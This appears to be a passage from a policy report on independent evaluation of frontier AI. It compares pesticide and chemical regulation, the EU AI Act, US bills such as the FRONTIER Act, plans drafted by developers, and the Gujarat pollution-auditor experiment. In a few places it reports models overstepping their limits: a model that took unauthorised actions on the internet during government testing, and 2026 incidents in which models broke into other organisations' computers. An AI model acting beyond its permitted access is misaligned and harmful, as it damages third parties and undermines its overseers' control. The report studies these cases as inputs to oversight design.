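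One of the nine studies tested glyphosate-trimesium, a form of glyphosate. Mie and Rudén (2022) reported in *What you don’t know can still hurt you* that this 2001 study, sponsored by Syngenta, found changes in how much young rats moved. ECHA accepted that the effect was real but set the study aside when it assessed glyphosate, because it could not tell whether an impurity was responsible. Mie and Rudén say the agency mistook water in the sample for an impurity. Companies no longer sell this form, so the study may have little relevance to current products, but EU officials could not consider that question until they knew the study existed.

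### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used the industrial chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it learned that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and by the mid-1980s it had found PFOA in public drinking water near the plant. US law requires a company to tell the EPA promptly when it obtains information that a chemical may pose a substantial risk.

The EPA learned of this evidence in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's internal documents while representing a farmer whose cattle were dying. The agency accused DuPont of breaking the reporting law. DuPont settled in 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a civil penalty of $10.25 million and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Scientists appointed under a separate legal settlement later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney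 and testicular cancer.

PFOA had been in use since the 1950s, so the 1976 law let companies keep selling it as an existing chemical. The EPA therefore had no detailed dossier to examine and depended on DuPont to report what it found. The duty to report was clear enough, but for 20 years nobody at the agency knew that DuPont had failed to meet it.

### The EU's transparency law

In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition that asked the EU to ban glyphosate and to let public authorities commission the studies used to approve pesticides. The Commission rejected the ban and still required companies to pay for the studies. It proposed more openness instead, which led to Regulation 2019/1381. Since 27 March 2021 the law has applied to pesticides and other products that EFSA assesses, such as food additives and genetically modified crops.

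A company must now notify EFSA of each study it commissions to support an application, giving the title, the scope, the laboratory and the planned dates. EU laboratories must notify EFSA separately. When the company applies, officials can compare the dossier with this list. If a study is missing from either and the company has no good explanation, the application is invalid. The company can reapply once it has supplied the missing study or notification, but then faces a six-month delay.

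EFSA also publishes the dossier early in the assessment, except for information it accepts as confidential, and asks the public whether other relevant evidence exists. If there is serious controversy or conflicting evidence, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission publicly funded studies to verify the company's. The law reserves this power for exceptional cases, so companies still produce most of the evidence.

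There is little evidence yet on whether companies now withhold less. The duty to notify covers only studies begun since the law took effect, and most of the missing neurotoxicity studies date from 2001 to 2007. Repeating Mie and Rudén's comparison on newer studies would be a good test, but it can take years for a study to reach a finished assessment.

Mie and Rudén could see what was missing from the dossiers because summaries were on EFSA's public website, but they needed American records to know what to look for. They suggest that EU authorities routinely compare their files with those of other governments and check applications against laboratories' master schedules. They also want authorities to commission future studies, so that a company cannot control the design or hide the result. Companies that withhold evidence, they suggest, should face heavier legal consequences.

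### What carries over to AI

The glyphosate assessment suggests how a developer's wording could enter an official judgement about AI even when the regulator has broad powers. A small team reviewing a long model report on a deadline may adopt the developer's summary, including the developer's opinion of outside research. Outsiders could measure this in the EU if the AI Office published its assessments alongside redacted versions of the reports.

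The spread of the ghost-written review more closely resembles what happens among officials who have no test results. California's emergency services office based much of its bulletin about Claude Mythos on Anthropic's own description, while British ministers could cite tests by a public institute. An important difference from the review is that everyone knows who wrote a system card. But that authorship can be hidden when a government bulletin or an expert report repeats a company's claim and later readers cite only the official version.

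Comparing files across borders would also work for AI. Developers give different evidence to the EU AI Office, California and the American and British testing institutes. If these bodies shared lists of the test results they had received, they might notice when a developer had shown a result to only one of them. The September dispute over British access to new models suggests that governments may sometimes refuse to share even when developers are willing.

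Good laboratory practice would be fairly easy to adapt to AI testing, because software can record every test run automatically. An independent quality check might have caught the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no" in its February risk report, but it would not have shown whether the survey was a sensible way to measure the danger.

The tests themselves are harder to copy. Toxicologists have agreed guidelines for a two-year cancer study in rats, and they can often find a dose that causes no harm and divide it, usually by 100, to set a safe limit for people. AI has no agreed equivalent of either the study or the safety margin. Regulators might also repeat a mistake made with pesticides if they took AI tests seriously only when the tests followed strict laboratory rules. Developers could afford to comply more easily than universities, so officials might end up giving the most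 weight to the companies' own results.

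## Requiring external evaluation: laws, proposals and who chooses the evaluator

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to test a general-purpose AI model itself, even if the developer objects. No law gives an American agency the same power, but Illinois now requires outside audits, and Congress is considering a national system of licensed evaluators. Most of these schemes let the developer choose and pay whoever checks its work. An experiment in India measured what happened to pollution audits when an outside body chose and paid the auditors instead.

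### What the European Commission can demand

Three articles of the EU's AI Act set out these powers, which the AI Office exercises for the Commission.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical records that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must give a reason and a deadline.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

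Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving misleading answers, refusing access or failing to take a required measure.

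An evaluation under Article 92 would be independent in the strict sense, because the Commission would choose the testers and the questions. But the Act provides for investigations rather than routine checks before release. Officials will often ask for documents first, so a developer's own account may influence whether they test the model. None of the three articles requires the Commission to publish its findings.

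### External evaluators under the EU Code

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must have independent outside evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, have experience testing models, and be able to keep the developer's information secure. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass.

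There are two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must justify using an exception or explain its choice of evaluators.

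The developer therefore makes the first judgement about whether it needs an external evaluator, and also chooses the evaluator. The exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one is reasonable while such evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more of them.

After releasing a model, signatories to the Code must also give some independent evaluators free research access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not take legal action against evaluators who follow the agreed rules. These terms address two complaints about voluntary practice: companies rarely report results for models without safeguards, and their terms of service often forbid safety research.

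### What American states require

California's SB 53 leaves decisions about outside evaluation to the developer. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must state the extent of their involvement. A company could probably meet the reporting requirement by truthfully stating that it used none. The state relies more on the companies' employees, whom the law protects if they report a catastrophic danger. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

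New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them each year. Illinois went further with independent third-party audits, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes as the main difference between the Illinois legislation and the laws in California and New York.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill was still before House committees in September. The Institute for Law and AI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, and that Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos had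 motivated her to join him. A developer's warning about its own model thus helped produce a proposal for outsiders to check developers.

The bill would create two kinds of check. The simpler one is a yearly audit for any developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The company would hire a third party to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The company and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The audit would be only as demanding as the framework, so a company with vague promises could pass easily.

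The more ambitious check would apply only to companies that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. They would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough. The standard would be that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Food and Drug Administration applies a similar test to medicines, but it has trial results for both benefits and risks. Honest verifiers could easily disagree about how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic.

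The process would go like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. It must describe any limits on its access.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the verifier's recommendations.
3. The verifier has another seven days to state whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The department can see the full version and review redactions that seem too broad.
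5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

Sending the report to officials and the developer at the same time would stop the developer from softening the findings first. Biogen, by contrast, saw drafts of the FDA's responses on its Alzheimer's drug. Reviewing redactions would also help in cases like METR's study of Anthropic's research, where the public had to trust that the company had good reasons for removing evidence.

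By the strict definition of independent assessment, the FRONTIER Act does well on who sets the questions, because the verifier proposes its own methods and the department approves them. It does fairly well on publication. But the developer still chooses and pays its licensed verifier.

Industry resisted an earlier draft of the bill. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". The introduced version kept audits and access to company records.

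### Plans that developers drafted

Anthropic has put forward three plans since June. The first was a framework that asked Congress to require independent safety testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous models. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. The framework lists four dangers that Anthropic's own safety documents already covered: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. In an essay published with the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that President Trump's June executive order should go further and make testing mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should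 block dangerous AI*, 2026).

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

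Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) is stricter. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, repeated the charge about this plan.

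In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a new standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers, using their funding, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would develop tests for AI models and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

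Industry would provide most of the money. The body would also consult the leading developers on its first tests, although Hassabis wants it to write its own secret tests later. Independent experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board. The essay encourages companies to publish model cards but does not call for the body to publish its own results.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom are former US government AI officials, note that three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar proposal, modelled on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it. Officials had probably started work before the essay appeared, since three days is very little time to prepare such a plan. The new body would be supervised by the SEC, which has much more experience with brokers than with biological weapons.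 Fortune (2026) explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator in this way.

Axios found in July that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on a single American system instead of separate state rules. Their agreement justifies reading the terms closely, but not rejecting them. A developer that wanted only to write its own reports would not ask for a body that could keep its models off the market, but a developer that does ask for one might still prefer a body that it funds and whose first tests it helped write.

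### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, proposes a private auditing profession on the model of financial accounting. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems.
- **AAL-2** adds more non-public information and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
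- **AAL-3** would take still less on trust, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

This kind of label would help an official who reads that an outside group "agreed" with a developer. METR's ten-day review of the September system card and its eleven-week study of Anthropic's research pace both count as external evaluation, but they justify very different amounts of confidence.

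The proposed audits would also cover more than developers' frameworks usually do. They would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. An auditor's conclusions would expire automatically when the facts behind them changed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors protect their independence by disclosing financial ties, working under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want governments to set up an "auditor of auditors", like the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. They call for urgent work on making auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit, and include an appendix on the risks of letting those companies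 pay and the alternatives. No developer drafted this scheme, but several co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that would probably carry out such audits.

### The proposals compared

The first row is already law. Developers drafted the plans in the third and fourth rows.

| Scheme | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Access | What the public sees | Who can stop a release |
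|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | Model and source code, on request | No duty to publish | The Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body tests models itself, with federal agencies | Mostly industry, through the body | Up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily | Developers' model cards | The body, once its tests are compulsory |
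| Anthropic's October bill and Amodei's November plan | October: evaluators need no licence | Unclear | November: evaluators work inside companies | Unclear | October: a court. November: the government, which could also block training |
| Brundage and colleagues | The company, on standard terms | Usually the company, until an alternative exists | Deep access to non-public information, under security controls | Summary or redacted report | Auditors would only report |

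### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting is still self-reporting, because the developer usually has to notice the problem and describe it. A legal duty at least makes a company tell officials about problems it might otherwise have kept to itself. Under the EU Code, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

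The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill drops that condition, so some of the 2026 break-ins might qualify. But it does not define "loss of control", and a company could argue that a model pursuing its assigned task on the wrong computer was never out of control.

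Members of the public could also submit confidential reports. This could matter most to an organisation that a model had broken into, since it would not have to wait for the developer to tell the government.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and sent the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

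The court had included several safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit team could take on no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify dishonest auditors. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

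Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly placed 233 in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

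1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate received 35,000.

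Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors reported just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same narrow range | 19% | 14% |
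| Pollution readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of particulate readings as illegal, but the back-checks found that 59% were. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% and understatement by 70%. Some auditors still misreported, as the first two rows show.

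Some audit firms worked in both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the reformed system, where someone other than the plant chose and paid them and might check their work, than at a plant in the old one. The improvement therefore cannot be due only to more honest firms joining the reform.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, but the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three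 percentage points, which could also have been chance.

The emissions estimate is less certain than the results on reporting because it depends partly on very high readings from a few plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had broken the rules before and had high levels of other pollutants.

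The experiment also cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group just as the bonus began. However, the researchers did not introduce the bonus at random.

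Better reports worked partly because the board could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once. More frequent inspections had less effect. In a related experiment, doubling government visits from about two to four a year led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution, according to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013).

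Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now chooses the auditor and plants pay a fixed cost, so neither plants nor officials can choose who does the audit. India's national audit rules of 2025 bar auditors from having relationships with the industries they check, but do not address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid, according to Mongabay India (2025).

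### What AI regulators could copy

The payment system would be the easiest part to adapt. A regulator could charge large developers a fee, put the money in a common fund and pay evaluators a fixed rate from it. Developers would still pay for the evaluations, but could not reward a favourable report with more work. The FRONTIER Act already provides for fees to run its register of developers, so funding evaluations this way would require a larger fee but not a new kind of power.

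A regulator could also assign evaluators from its list of licensed organisations, after excluding any with a conflict of interest. The choice would be less random than in Gujarat, because there are only a few developers and perhaps two or three groups able to test for a particular danger, but it would still prevent a developer from passing over the strictest group. Assignment matters more in such a small market, because an evaluator that loses one of five possible clients loses a much larger share of its potential business than an auditor that loses one of hundreds of factories.

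Government institutes could do the back-checks. Suppose an evaluator misreports several test results, and an institute repeats each result with a probability of 20%. If repeating a test always exposes a false result, the chance of catching the evaluator at least once is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ, where *n* is the number of false results

That is 49% for three false results and 89% for ten. The institute would need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and software. Otherwise, a difference in results that had an innocent cause might look like fraud.

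Accuracy bonuses would be harder to copy. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so there was a reasonably clear right answer. An evaluator judging whether a model could help design a new weapon has no such measurement to match, so a bonus might reward agreement with the official view. Back-checks are also limited because they can expose a false result but not a badly chosen test.

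### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Critics doubt that there are enough qualified auditors. An article in Fortune (2026) that supports the FRONTIER Act acknowledges that most expertise in the safety of frontier models is inside the companies that build them. If every developer suddenly needed an auditor, weak firms might take the work and approve whatever they saw. The article argues that the law would create a market that attracts engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers. The bill also allows time for this, since the largest developers would not need a verifier until at least a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one that could take on a client.

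In its comments on a proposed framework for pre-release testing, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that government assessment could be faster than building a private testing industry from nothing, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire testers if it pays enough. The shortage of testers is a good reason to begin with the largest developers, but it doesn't justify letting them choose their evaluators.

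Giving evaluators access creates a security risk, because each one is another possible source of a leak. A stolen copy of a model, or a description of its safeguards, could be very valuable to attackers and competitors. Evaluations can also go wrong in other ways. During the British institute's tests of Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions on the internet. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Evaluators could work on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, with only some of the team seeing the most sensitive material.

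Developers could use the same precautions to obstruct a review. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires security rules for the largest developers' verifiers to be "narrowly tailored", and requires verifiers to report any material limit on their access. For the simpler yearly audits, it lets companies restrict note-taking and copying with fewer conditions, which could make long documents harder to check.

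Delay matters more in AI than in most industries. Only ten weeks separate Claude Fable 5.1 from its successor, so a 30-day review would take up more than 40% of that time. A developer can lose less time by doing some of its own preparations during the review. But if a model has found flaws in important software, a month's wait also postpones the repairs, unless defenders get access first.

The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem by having the company assessed every six months rather than requiring approval for each release. At the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, two or three new models could come out between reports. The verifier would have to issue a new report within seven days of deciding that a model had invalidated its earlier conclusions, but by then people might already be using the model. The Institute for Security and Technology found a different weakness in the framework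 it reviewed. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, for example because it was understaffed, developers could release their models without waiting.

The objection with the strongest evidence is that evaluators depend on repeat business. Gujarat's auditors were qualified and certified, and could keep a client for only a limited time, but most particulate readings were still suspiciously close to the legal limit. Supporters of licensing can point out that the Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence for approving a model that proved too dangerous. But Gujarat could also punish dishonest auditors this way, and an AI verifier's mistake might stay hidden for years. The FRONTIER Act would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This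 may persuade more firms to enter the market, but it removes one of their reasons to be strict. Regular back-checks would give the department evidence about a verifier's work before anything went wrong.

Finally, a law that specifies today's tests could keep requiring them after they stop being useful. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of verification, says competing verifiers could keep improving their methods. Each verifier would need a plan for keeping up with technology, and the department could revoke its licence if its methods became obsolete. Hassabis's proposed standards body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months.

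Competition among verifiers is a good answer to outdated tests, but it could also lead to weaker tests. If developers choose their verifier, a verifier can win clients by inventing a more accurate method or a more lenient one, and officials may find it hard to tell the two apart. Assigning verifiers to developers would let verifiers keep trying different methods without letting developers pick the easiest.
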